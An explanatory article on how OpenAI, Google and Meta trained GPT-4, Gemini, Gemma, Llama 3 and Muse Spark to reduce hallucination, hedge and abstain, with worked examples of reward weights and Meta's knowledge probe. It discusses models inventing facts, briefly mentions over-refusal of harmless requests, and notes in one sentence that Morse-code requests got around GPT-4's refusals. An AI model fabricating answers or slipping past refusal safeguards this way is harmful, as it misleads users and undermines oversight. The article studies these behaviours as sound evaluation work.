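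OpenAI measured closed-domain hallucinations partly with human evaluation and partly with GPT-4 as an automatic classifier, but GPT-4 had also labelled the training pairs. If GPT-4 overlooked a missing "not", the error would go uncorrected in training and uncounted by the classifier. The human evaluation could have caught it, but OpenAI gives one combined figure of 29 points and doesn't report how often the people and the classifier agreed.

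Even if both tests were perfect, their scores couldn't show how much either pipeline contributed, because GPT-4 also had a stronger base model, which does better on many benchmarks before any post-training.

### What TruthfulQA measures

OpenAI's only public evidence for the pipelines themselves is a score on TruthfulQA. The company says its hallucination mitigations raised accuracy to around 60%, from 30% for an earlier version that it doesn't identify.

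*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat things that people wrongly believe. It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin, Hilton and Evans tried their first questions on that model and threw out the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them.

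TruthfulQA is based on the idea that a model trained to imitate web text should learn the web's mistakes, and that a larger model should learn them better. Lin and colleagues found that the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, and therefore expected more improvement from fine-tuning with an objective other than imitation than from scale alone. GPT-4's results fit this well. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF.

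The TruthfulQA results are better evidence about training than GPT-4's 19- and 29-point leads over GPT-3.5, because they include a comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training. But that comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training. According to the launch page, OpenAI applied the same RLHF process to GPT-4 as to GPT-3.5. If that process included the hallucination pipelines, they alone can't explain why GPT-4 ended up so far ahead. OpenAI also says it didn't check its RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions, which had been public since 2021.

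The test is a poor match for both pipelines. It can't detect closed-domain hallucination because it gives the model no source text to stay within. Its wrong answers do count as open-domain hallucinations, but they repeat claims that many people have already written down, unlike the dissertation titles that GPT-4o and the other models made up for Kalai. A model could learn to reject superstitions about mirrors and still invent titles, because the web has many articles debunking superstitions and none about non-existent dissertations.

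OpenAI also used a multiple-choice version of the test, in which the model selects an answer instead of writing one. One of OpenAI's examples asks for the surname of an American guitarist, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the correct answer is Perkins. The example shows that a familiar name can lead the model to a wrong answer, but it doesn't show what the model would have written without the answer choices.

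In the original study, GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions with its best prompt, and a human participant managed 94%. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 60% because they are for written answers, where "No comment" counts as truthful. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative. On the original multiple-choice task, no model did significantly better than random guessing.

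### Calibration before and after

One of OpenAI's results went in the wrong direction: the loss of calibration that Kalai and Vempala cite. OpenAI measured it on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For each question it took the probability that the model gave to each of the four options and sorted these probabilities into bands. It then compared the model's confidence in each band with how often the options there were correct. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap:

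ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of probabilities in band b and N is the total number. OpenAI found an ECE of 0.007 for the pre-trained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. On average, the model's probabilities were off by less than one percentage point before post-training and by more than seven afterwards.

GPT-4 doesn't seem to have lost knowledge during post-training. The base and post-trained models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI used elsewhere in the report. But post-training made GPT-4's probabilities a worse guide to whether it was right, and so less useful for deciding when it should abstain.

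Users mostly see GPT-4's words, though, rather than its internal probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared those probabilities with the confidence GPT-4 stated when asked for a number. The stated confidence was substantially better calibrated, even after the researchers applied a standard correction to both. So at least some information about the model's own uncertainty survived post-training. But users had to ask for it, and nothing in OpenAI's account of the two pipelines suggests that the company trained GPT-4 to volunteer it.

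OpenAI noticed that GPT-4 tended to hedge. It worried that people might trust a model because it sounded cautious, even though it was not always accurate about its own limits. Hedging helps readers only if the model does it more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

### What OpenAI left out

The system card gives far more detail about refusing harmful requests than about reducing hallucination, and the refusal training it describes doesn't address whether an answer is true. OpenAI used what it calls rule-based reward models, which are GPT-4 classifiers that sort answers into categories according to a written rubric. The categories include a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content and a safe answer. The classification determines an extra reward during reinforcement learning. The classifier would put an invented dissertation title with the safe answers, because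 it contains nothing harmful and isn't a refusal.

OpenAI published an example rubric for these classifiers, with instructions and a sample classification, but published nothing similar for the loop. The exact wording of the instruction to "list all hallucinations" matters because a strict version might flag "a three-month closure" as absent from the library notice, while a lenient one would accept it as a fair inference from the dates. OpenAI later added a paragraph to the card about requests in Morse code that got around refusals, but did not change its account of the hallucination work.

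It also doesn't give the number of flagged answers, the number of self-checked pairs, or their share of the reward model's data. It doesn't identify the texts OpenAI used for the closed-domain prompts, either. A team could build a similar loop from the four steps, but it wouldn't know whether it needed a thousand pairs or a million.

OpenAI could have measured GPT-4's accuracy as a checker fairly easily by having people read a few hundred of the final rewrites and count the remaining hallucinations. That count would have replaced the made-up 12% above with a real number. An ablation would have taken more work, because OpenAI would have had to repeat at least the reward-model and reinforcement-learning stages without the self-checked pairs, and then compare the two models on its closed-domain test. The comparison would have shown how much of the 29-point gain came from the loop and how much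 from GPT-4 being a better reader than GPT-3.5.

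## How did Google train Gemini to use sources, answer from memory and hedge?

Google published *Gemini*, its first report on its Gemini models, on 6 December 2023, about nine months after GPT-4. OpenAI had described two kinds of error and how it collected data to reduce each. Google described three behaviours it wanted from the model and gave a test result for each, with and without the relevant training. It published much less about the training data.

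### The three behaviours

The table gives a prompt and a good answer for each behaviour. The first prompt is Google's own example, and the other two use the invented notice about the Northgate Library roof.

| Behaviour | Prompt | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answering | Who is the prime minister of India? | Narendra Modi (in December 2023) |
| Attribution | Using only this notice, write an email telling borrowers where to return books. | An email that names the Mill Street branch and adds nothing of its own, such as opening hours |
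| Hedging | According to this notice, how much will the repairs cost? | The notice doesn't give a cost. |

"Closed-book" means the model has no source to work from. Google includes partly creative requests in this category, such as a 500-word speech in favour of renewable energy, where the tone can be one-sided but the facts still have to be right. Attribution covers summaries, answers drawn from a long source such as a book, citations to supplied snippets, and conversions such as turning part of a meeting transcript into an email.

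Google uses "hedging" to mean acknowledging that a prompt has no proper answer, either because the supplied text doesn't contain one or because the question rests on a false premise. For example, if a user asks when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, the model should point out that she won two. This differs from the usual meaning of hedging, which is softening a claim with words like "probably".

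Attribution corresponds to GPT-4's closed-domain category, and closed-book answering to its open-domain one. Google added hedging, which is what the model should do instead of inventing an answer, not a new kind of error. An invented repair cost is still a closed-domain hallucination, and an invented third prize is still an open-domain one.

The addition doesn't cover every question whose answer the model doesn't know, though. Adam Kalai's dissertation has a title, so a question about the title is answerable and falls under closed-book answering, even for a model that never learned it. Google's stated aim for closed-book answering is only that the model should not give incorrect information. Google doesn't specify whether the model should admit ignorance, which is the case at the centre of Schulman's argument about fine-tuning.

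Leaving that case out makes the data much easier to produce. A question about Curie's third Nobel Prize is unanswerable for every model, so a labeller can write the right response without finding out what a particular model knows. The same is true of the repair cost, because the labeller can read the notice.

### How Google trained for them

Google describes the training in one sentence, saying it produced the behaviours by "curating targeted supervised-fine tuning datasets and performing RLHF". It adds that the model had no search or other retrieval tools in the tests, so any improvement came from training.

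Google doesn't say how large the datasets were, who wrote them, or which behaviours came mainly from SFT and which from RLHF. For instruction tuning in general, it set the proportions of different kinds of data by testing mixtures on smaller models, aiming to balance helpfulness with reducing harms, including hallucinations. Google says the results carried over well to larger models and that data quality mattered more than quantity.

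Using small models to choose a mixture is a sensible way to save compute for attribution and false-premise questions, where the right answer doesn't depend on the model's size. It is riskier for closed-book questions, because a small model may never have learned a fact that a large one knows. Gekhman and colleagues found that whether a model already knows a fact matters in fine-tuning.

Google describes its training on harmful requests in far more detail, as OpenAI's system card does. Google lists about 20 types of harm, and had experts or language models write queries for each type. It compared the model's responses side by side to find weak areas, and created new SFT examples for those areas. To write them, a model revised its own responses and chose between candidates, guided by Google's content policies. This procedure loosely follows Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model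 corrects itself against written principles. Google could have used a similar procedure to make hedging examples, but it doesn't say that it did.

### A reward model with separate scores

The reward models in earlier sections give each answer a single score, which has to cover everything a rater might like or dislike about it. Google trained a "multi-headed" reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives separate scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety. A weighted sum combines them:

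r = w_h · helpfulness + w_f · factuality + w_s · safety

Google hasn't published the weights or any scores, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the model is asked the dissertation question and produces two candidate answers, a made-up title and "I don't know."

| Answer | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
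| Invented title | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | **0.76** | 0.52 |
| "I don't know" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.60 | **0.72** |

If most of the weight were on helpfulness, reinforcement learning would push the model towards inventing titles. Moving enough weight from helpfulness to factuality reverses the preference, even though the raters' judgments of both answers stay the same. Safety makes no difference, because both answers are equally safe. The admission scores higher whenever the factuality weight is more than about 0.71 times the helpfulness weight (0.5/0.7).

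If factuality and helpfulness are scored separately rather than in a single score, a developer can ask careful fact-checkers to label factuality and ordinary users to label helpfulness, and can later adjust the balance between the two without collecting new data.

But the factuality score depends on how well the reward model recognises false claims. If the invented title is plausible enough to score 0.7 for factuality instead of 0.1, its total under the second set of weights rises to 0.82, and it again scores higher than the admission. The factuality weight would then have to be more than five times the helpfulness weight for the admission to score higher, and a model trained with such weights would probably decline many questions it could answer. GPT-4's reward model had the same difficulty with titles it had never seen, and dividing the score into three parts doesn't remove it.

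Google's sentence about the weighted sum is also ambiguous. It could describe how Google combined the scores during reinforcement learning, as in this example, or how it balanced the three objectives while training the reward model.

### What the tests found

Google compared two versions of Gemini Pro, the middle-sized model. Both had instruction tuning, but only one had the training aimed at factuality. This is a closer comparison than OpenAI's between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which had different base models.

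Google later revised the report and changed some of the results. The table gives both sets, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where Google published them.

| Test | Version of the report | Without factuality training | With factuality training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality: inaccurate responses (lower is better) | First | 7.9% [7%, 9%] | 3.4% [2.8%, 4.1%] |
| | Revised | 6.7% [5.8%, 7.8%] | 3.8% [3.1%, 4.8%] |
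| Attribution: AIS score (higher is better) | First | 40.2% [37.9%, 42.4%] | 59.7% [57.2%, 61.9%] |
| | Revised | 40.2% [37.9%, 42.5%] | 60.0% [57.6%, 62.1%] |
| Hedging: accuracy (higher is better) | First | 0% | 69.3% |
| | Revised | 0% | 69.3% |

For the factuality test, human annotators fact-checked every response to a set of mostly closed-book prompts, and Google reported the share they judged inaccurate. Annotators can look things up, which avoids the circularity of having a model check claims against its own memory. If Google calculated the confidence intervals in the standard way for a percentage, the annotators checked roughly 3,000 responses from each model for the first version. A sample that large makes the improvement very unlikely to be due to chance.

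The inaccuracy rate doesn't show whether training changed the number of correct answers. Out of 1,000 prompts, the untrained model would give 79 inaccurate responses and the trained one 34. The trained model might have answered the other 45 correctly or declined to answer them. It could also have declined 200 prompts that the untrained model answered correctly, and its inaccuracy rate would still be 3.4%, provided that annotators don't count "I don't know" as inaccurate. Google doesn't explain how annotators treated such responses, or how they judged a long speech with one wrong date in it.

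AIS stands for "attributable to identified sources". An annotator reads a response beside its source and checks whether each claim could correctly begin with "according to this source". An email that sends borrowers to Mill Street passes if the source gives that address. If the email adds that the branch is open until 8 pm and the source doesn't say so, it fails, even if the hours are correct. Training raised the score from 40% to about 60%, which Google describes as a 50% increase, so about four in ten responses still failed.

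Google measured hedging with an automatic test that it doesn't describe, and accuracy rose from 0% to 69.3%. The test seems to have contained only unanswerable prompts, or to have counted only those, because a model that never hedged would otherwise have earned credit for answering the answerable ones and scored above 0%. A model that hedged on every question would score 100% on such a test, so the result doesn't show whether the training made Gemini hedge on questions it could have answered.

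The zero could also reflect how Google picked the prompts, which it doesn't describe in any detail. If it picked prompts that the earlier model had failed, the baseline would have to be zero, much as questions taken from ChatGPT's mistakes would lower GPT-3.5's score.

### What Google changed in the revision

In both versions of the report, Google says that factuality training halved the rate of inaccuracy. The rate fell by 57% in the first set of figures and by 43% in the revised set. Google doesn't explain the change. It may have tested a different version of the model on different prompts, since the revised table calls the model "Gemini API Pro", a slightly different name, and its wider intervals suggest a smaller test of perhaps 2,000 responses. Both sets of figures still show that the training reduced inaccuracy, and the attribution and hedging results barely changed.

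The revision changed the description of the training more than it changed the results. In December 2023, Google listed the three behaviours among its measures for reducing harm and said it had trained the model to do them. In the revision, it lists them in the evaluation chapter as three aspects of factuality that it tests. The definitions and examples are almost the same, but the passage no longer includes the sentence about targeted SFT datasets and RLHF or the statement that the results didn't involve tools.

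The revision does describe post-training in general more fully. The stages are the usual supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The prompts came from vendors, licensed sources and models. Experts or models wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning, and people sometimes revised the models' answers. Raters gave feedback on factuality, creativity, safety and other criteria. During reinforcement learning, Google alternated between improving Gemini against the reward model and improving the reward model with new data.

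The revision therefore gives more detail about Gemini's training overall but less about how Google trained it to be factual. It also omits the separate scores and the weighted sum from its description of reward-model training. Google may have stopped using them, or it may have just cut the sentence.

### The same sentence in three Gemma reports

Google also releases Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone can download. In the first report on them, *Gemma* (2024), Google says it followed Gemini in adding data to encourage "in-context attribution, hedging, and refusals to minimize hallucinations". Google says this improved the model's results on factuality tests without making it worse at anything else the company measured, but the report gives no figures for either claim.

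*Gemma 2* (2024) repeats the sentence almost word for word, and so does the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which omits only the reference to Gemini. In all three reports, the rest of the paragraph is about removing bad examples from the training data.

Unlike the Gemini report, the sentence lists abstentions ("refusals to minimize hallucinations") separately from hedging. It also leaves out closed-book accuracy, which the Gemini report included. The three kinds of data are there to teach the model to stay within a source, recognise a bad question and decline to answer, not to teach it new facts. That is what one would expect from a team that accepted Schulman's argument, though Google doesn't mention it.

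Other parts of the recipe fit the argument less well. For Gemma 2, a larger "teacher" model wrote most of the SFT answers. The smaller "student" model also wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher's answers can include facts that the student never learned, which is the problem Schulman warned about. The attribution and false-premise data avoid this problem because the right response is the same for both models. The abstention data avoid it only if Google checked what each student knew, and the Gemma reports don't describe such a check.

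The size of Gemma 2's reward model may help a little to reduce fabrication. The reward model was about ten times as large as the model being trained, so it had a better chance of detecting false claims that the smaller model would miss. But Google says it designed the new reward model with more emphasis on conversation, and doesn't mention factual accuracy as a reason for its size.

For the first Gemma models, Google also explained how it chose the SFT mixture:

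1. It gave the same held-out prompts to a test model and a baseline model.
2. It shuffled each pair of responses, so that their order gave nothing away.
3. It asked a larger model which response was better, guided by written rubrics.
4. It repeated this with separate sets of prompts for factuality, creativity, safety and following instructions.

On the factuality prompts, the judge, like a reward model, may not recognise a false claim about something it never learned. Google says it aligned its judges with human preferences, which would help them assess tone more than facts.

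By the time of Gemma 3, Google's reinforcement learning rewarded helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning, instruction-following and multilingual ability, and in some way penalized harmful output. Factuality isn't on the list, so the extra data is the only factuality training Google describes for the model.

Gemma 3 improved on Gemma 2 much more when answering from a source than when answering from memory. On FACTS Grounding, a Google test of whether answers stay faithful to a supplied document, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 74.9, up from 62.4 for the Gemma 2 model of the same size. On SimpleQA, a set of questions that models answer from memory, the score rose from 9.2 to 10.0. Both models had attribution data, so its presence doesn't explain the gain on FACTS Grounding. Gemma 3 can also read much longer texts and had a new post-training recipe, and either could explain the gain.

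### From memory to search

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes work on factuality across three generations of Google's larger models. For Gemini 1.5, Google concentrated on the model's knowledge of the world and on keeping answers faithful to the supplied context, and this work led to FACTS Grounding. Gemini 2.0 was the first family that Google trained to call tools such as Google Search directly. Gemini 2.5 can write a search query, reason about the results, and then search again to fill gaps or check its answer.

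In the revised Gemini 1.0 report, Google compared an early Pro model with a copy it had fine-tuned to use tools. The copy scored higher on a test of questions about current events (70.8% versus 39.2%) and on Natural Questions, a set of ordinary search queries (68.0% versus 59.0%).

A model with search can look up a dissertation title instead of inventing one or saying it doesn't have the answer. Attribution matters more with search, because the results are a supplied text that the model has to report accurately. Hedging still matters when the search finds nothing or finds several pages that repeat the same mistake. The model also needs some ability to detect gaps in its knowledge so that it searches when necessary.

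The Gemini 2.5 report describes this behaviour in some detail but not the training behind it. Google writes that the model "has learned to use search and other tools", without saying what it was rewarded for. The reward might have checked only the final answer, or it might have checked whether the sources support each claim. A model trained the second way might behave quite differently when its sources are poor. Google says that it put more computing power into reinforcement learning and used both verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards", in which a model produces the feedback, but it doesn't connect either kind to factuality. Google also used Gemini to help control the quality of its training data, but gives no error rate for that work.

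The accompanying scores are for finished models, and they are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0% on SimpleQA and 87.8% on FACTS Grounding, compared with 24.9% and 80.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26.9% on SimpleQA, slightly below the 29.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It did far better than its predecessor at mathematics and coding, so better reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee better recall. Neither test isolates the ability to recognise an unanswerable question, so there is no later figure to compare with the 69.3% from 2023.

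## How does Llama 3's knowledge probe work?

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta checked each model's knowledge. The report covers models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that anyone can download. Google's Gemma reports mention training data for abstention but describe no such check. Meta's description consists of six numbered steps and a few sentences around them, but it explains more about abstention than OpenAI's GPT-4 documents or Google's Gemini reports do.

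Meta followed the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, citing Gekhman and colleagues in support. It therefore looked for questions that Llama 3 answered with specific false claims, and wrote training examples in which the model declines to answer them.

### The six steps

1. Take a snippet of text from the pre-training data.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about the snippet.
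3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the snippet as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and incorrect, have Llama 3 write an abstention (which Meta calls a refusal).

In step 3, Llama 3 presumably answers the question without the snippet, since otherwise the test would measure reading rather than memory. The judge in step 4 has the snippet, so it can check an open-domain answer by comparing it with that text. This avoids the difficulty that GPT-4 had in checking claims about the world.

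Meta doesn't explain why it scores informativeness separately, but a correctness score alone wouldn't distinguish an invented dissertation title from an admission that the model isn't sure. A model that already says it isn't sure doesn't need correcting, and extra abstentions in the training data might make it abstain too often. TruthfulQA also scores informativeness separately, but it does so to catch models that stay truthful by saying nothing useful.

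### Why the questions come from the training data

Meta based the probe's questions on pre-training text rather than on a ready-made set of trivia questions because it wanted to bring the model's answers into line with facts the model had already read. If Llama 3 answers a question about such a text correctly, it has retained the fact. If every answer is wrong, it hasn't, and by Meta's principle the model should learn to admit that it doesn't know the fact rather than learn it.

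The method is also practical. The snippet supplies the reference answer, so nobody has to look it up, and a pre-training set of 15.6 trillion tokens can yield an almost unlimited number of questions.

A language model doesn't necessarily remember the text it was trained on. Meta tested how often its models reproduced passages of their training data word for word. On short English passages, the 405-billion-parameter model did so 1.13% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 0.26% of the time. A model can know a fact without being able to reproduce the sentence it came from, so these figures are weak evidence of how many facts the models know. But they do show why Meta couldn't assume that Llama 3 knew everything in its training data.

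The drawback is that every question has an answer somewhere in the training data. None of the questions are about people who don't exist or events after the end of 2023, when the data stop. The model has to generalise from facts that were in the data but that it didn't retain to facts that were never in the data. Experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest this can work, since their models abstained more as questions became less familiar.

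Meta also trained Llama 3 to use a search engine for recent events, and to call tools only when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) activates them. Meta doesn't explain how this training fits with the abstention data. Ideally, the model would search for a dissertation title when it can and abstain when it can't. But if all the abstention examples came from conversations without tools, the model might not learn that distinction.

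### Four questions with ten answers each

Suppose the first three steps have produced four questions, with ten sampled answers to each. The answers and the cost of the library roof are made up for this example.

| Question | Answer in the snippet | Ten sampled answers | Correct | Informative and incorrect | Abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which element did the Curies name after Poland? | Polonium | "Polonium" nine times, "radium" once | 9 | 1 | No |
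| What is the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation? | The true title | Ten titles, all wrong | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| How much did Northgate Library's roof repairs cost? | £85,000 | Ten versions of "It depended on the damage" | 0 | 0 | No |
| How many questions does TruthfulQA have? | 817 | "817" five times, other numbers five times | 5 | 5 | Unclear |

The dissertation question clearly meets the rule. Llama 3 would write something like "I don't know the title of his dissertation", and Meta would add that to the training data. The rule gives the same result whether the model produces ten different titles, which suggests that it is guessing, or the same wrong title ten times, which suggests that it has learned something false. The repeated error may be harder to train away, because the model shows no sign of uncertainty that it could learn to act on.

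Meta wouldn't train the model to abstain on the polonium question, but it isn't clear what it would do with the question instead. It could train on one of the nine correct answers or discard the question. If it discarded such questions, the data from the probe would contain only abstentions, and the model would have to learn from other data when to answer. Meta says it used the data to encourage the model to answer only what it knows, which suggests it kept some correct answers but doesn't confirm it.

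The vague answers about the library roof don't get an abstention either, because the model hasn't made anything up. A user would still be better off with a plain "I don't know".

The TruthfulQA question is the hardest. Half of the answers are correct, so they aren't consistently wrong, and step 6, read literally, wouldn't train the model to abstain. But Meta also says that it wanted the model to decline questions it is "unsure about", which seems to describe a model that is right half the time. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, the model should abstain if a wrong answer loses 3 points, but answer if it loses none. Gekhman and colleagues' results support a third option, training on the correct answer, because facts that a model sometimes gets right made the best training examples in their experiments.

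### The settings Meta left out

In this pseudocode, capitals mark the choices that someone repeating the procedure would have to make for themselves.

```
data = []
for snippet in CHOOSE(pretraining_data, N):
    question = llama("Write a factual question", snippet)
    answers  = sample(llama, question, K, temperature=T)

    bad = 0
    for answer in answers:
        correct     = judge_correct(answer, snippet)
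        informative = judge_informative(answer)
        if informative and not correct:
            bad = bad + 1

    if bad / K >= C:
        data.add(question, llama("Write an abstention", question))
    else:
        data.add(OTHER(question, answers))

train(llama, data, STAGE)
```

| Setting | Meaning | What Meta discloses |
|---|---|---|
| CHOOSE | How to select snippets | Only that they come from the pre-training data |
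| N | How many snippets to use | Nothing |
| K | Answers per question | Nothing for the probe; 10 to 30 when choosing the best answer for ordinary training examples |
| T | Temperature, or how random the sampling is | Nothing for the probe; 0.6 in the last round of multilingual data |
| C | Share of bad answers that triggers an abstention | Only the word "consistently" |
| OTHER | What to do with the remaining questions, including those answered correctly | Nothing definite |
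| STAGE | Where the data enter training | Probably SFT, since Meta lists synthetic data for specific capabilities as a source of SFT data |

The choice of snippets affects which questions the model learns to decline. About a quarter of Llama 3's pre-training data was mathematics and reasoning and another 17% was code, so a random sample would include many snippets that don't suit factual questions. Snippets about obscure people would produce many more abstentions than snippets about famous ones.

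The number of samples and the cut-off determine how often the model learns to decline questions about facts it partly knows. The next table shows the chance that a question gets an abstention, assuming every answer is informative and has the same independent chance of being correct.

| Chance that each answer is correct | All 5 must be wrong | All 10 must be wrong | All 30 must be wrong | At least 8 of 10 must be wrong |
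|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% | 93% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% | 68% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | about 0% | 5% |

If the model gets a fact right one time in five, the chance that the question gets an abstention depends on the rule. It is about one in three if all of five sampled answers must be wrong, almost zero if all of 30 must be wrong, and about two in three if eight wrong answers out of ten are enough. All three rules are reasonable readings of "consistently". A developer might choose the loosest mainly to prevent fabrication, or the strictest to avoid over-abstention.

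The result also depends on temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so all ten answers would be the same. For the TruthfulQA question, they would be all correct or all wrong, depending on which number had the slightly higher probability.

The judge can also make mistakes. Suppose the model never gets a fact right, but the judge accepts 5% of its wrong answers. The judge would reject all ten answers only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the strict rule would miss about 40% of the questions where the model most needs to abstain. Meta gives no error rate for this judge. It also used Llama 3 to grade the quality of other training data, and found that those grades often differed from its reward model's scores.

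Meta gave details like these for some other skills. It generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for coding, and it found through ablations that using 0.1% long-context examples best balanced performance on long and short texts. It also reported that a strict filter on coding data initially lowered benchmark results because it removed too many difficult problems. A similar finding about the cut-off for abstention would have been useful. The share of factuality examples is also unknown, because Meta's breakdown of its SFT data has no separate category for them. They may be part of "General English", which makes up 53% of the examples.

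### Which Llama 3 takes the test?

A probe measures one model's knowledge. In the report, "Llama 3" usually means the 405-billion-parameter model, and Meta doesn't say whether it ran the probe separately on the two smaller ones. If it used the large model's results for all three, the 8-billion-parameter model would have learned to abstain only on facts that the large model hadn't learned either. Any correct answers in the data could include facts that the small model had never learned, which is the problem Schulman warned about and the probe was supposed to solve.

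Meta's work on other skills could support either guess. The smaller models improved a lot at coding when Meta trained them on data from a larger one. But Meta adjusted the safety data for each size, because the 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety examples to match the 70-billion-parameter one.

Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each time fine-tuning from a pre-trained checkpoint and generating new synthetic data with the latest models. The first round might teach the model to abstain on the dissertation question. If Meta then ran the probe on this model before the second round, the model would abstain, the judge would mark its answers as uninformative, and the rule would produce no abstention for the new data. A model trained from the checkpoint on only that data could go back to inventing titles. Meta could avoid this by keeping the old abstentions or by always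 running the probe on the base model, but the report doesn't describe either precaution.

### When the training text is wrong

The probe treats each snippet as true. Suppose a snippet claims that the measles vaccine causes autism, and the question asks whether it does. If Llama 3 correctly answers "no" ten times, the judge marks all ten answers as incorrect because they contradict the snippet. Because they are also informative, the rule replaces a correct answer with an abstention. If Llama 3 repeats the false claim instead, the judge marks it as correct.

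Meta says it collected "a limited set of labeled factuality data" because pre-training data aren't always correct or consistent. This set covers sensitive topics on which false or contradictory statements are common. Meta doesn't name the topics, say who labelled the data, or give the number of examples. It also doesn't explain whether the right response was to correct the false statement, describe the disagreement or decline to answer.

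The labelled set is a sensible addition, because the most common claim in the training data on sensitive topics may be false. It can't correct mistakes on other topics, though. If a web page gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, the probe will treat that year as correct. Meta filtered its pre-training data for quality, partly with a classifier that identified the kind of text Wikipedia would cite. This probably removed many unreliable pages, but it didn't check individual facts.

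The labelled data may also conflict with Meta's principle of not adding knowledge. If Llama 3 has learned a false claim about vaccines and the label gives the true one, training on the label teaches the model something new. That's probably worth it for a small set of important questions, where abstaining would leave a user with the false claims common online.

### No measurement of the result

Meta reports no test of whether any of this worked. Its benchmarks for the post-trained language models cover general knowledge and instruction-following, mathematics and reasoning, coding, other languages, tool use and long texts, but none measures hallucination or abstention. On the general-knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a model gets no credit for saying it doesn't know.

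The closest match is SQuAD V2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. It tests whether a model can find an answer in a text rather than whether it already knows one. Meta ran it only on the base models, before the factuality training.

Meta also had annotators compare answers from Llama 3 and its competitors on about 7,000 prompts and choose the ones they preferred. Meta found that tone, structure and length heavily influenced their choices. This kind of comparison could easily reward a confident, made-up answer over "I don't know".

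Meta measured "false refusals", but only on harmless requests that sound risky, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. A model could answer all of these requests and still decline half the factual questions it could answer. Meta could have used the probe to measure how often Llama 3 declines questions it can answer, by holding back from training some questions it had answered correctly and counting how many it declined afterward. Without such figures, the best evidence comes from independent researchers who have tested similar probes.

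### Meta's disclosures after Llama 3

The 2024 report predates Llama 4 (2025) and Muse Spark (April 2026), so it doesn't show whether Meta used the probe again for either. Muse Spark is a reasoning model, and outsiders can't download it as they can Llama 3. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models because only selected partners could build on it at launch.

Meta's documents for Muse Spark also have a different purpose. Meta said its new safety reports would cover risk assessments, evaluation results, the reasons for releasing a model and its remaining limitations. The hallucination section of the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, follows this plan, giving the test results that were missing for Llama 3 but no training method.

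One of the tests is SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions with checked answers. Meta reports the share of questions each model got right, both out of all questions and out of those it attempted. Readers can use these two figures to calculate how many questions in every hundred each model got right, got wrong or didn't attempt.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
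| Muse Spark | 68 | 23 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 46 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 36 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 19 | 5 |

Meta concludes that Muse Spark balances accuracy well with abstaining when it should. Muse Spark abstained on a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but it still gave wrong answers to 23% of all questions and abstained on 9%.

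Another result shows more directly how well the model can tell when its answers are right. Meta asked each model to state its confidence in its answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Muse Spark's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This was the lowest figure of the four models, though none did better than 65%. Because the exam is so hard, the model may have a better sense of its limits on ordinary questions.

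Muse Spark's results on impossible requests were mixed. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions that are ambiguous or have no answer, it correctly abstained 59.1% of the time, while the other three models did so 64% to 65% of the time. But when a question referred to a missing image, it made up an answer only 35.0% of the time, compared with 48.8% for GPT-5.4 and more than 80% for the other two. These tests are closer to what Google called hedging than to Llama 3's probe, because the right response doesn't depend on which facts the model has learned.

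Calibration improved in the next version. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives a calibration error of 23.4 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 50.3 for the original model. Both figures are for finished models, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. The report also identifies "input hallucination" as the main area for improvement in an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.67 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 1.22 for GPT-5.5 and 1.34 for Claude Opus 4.8.

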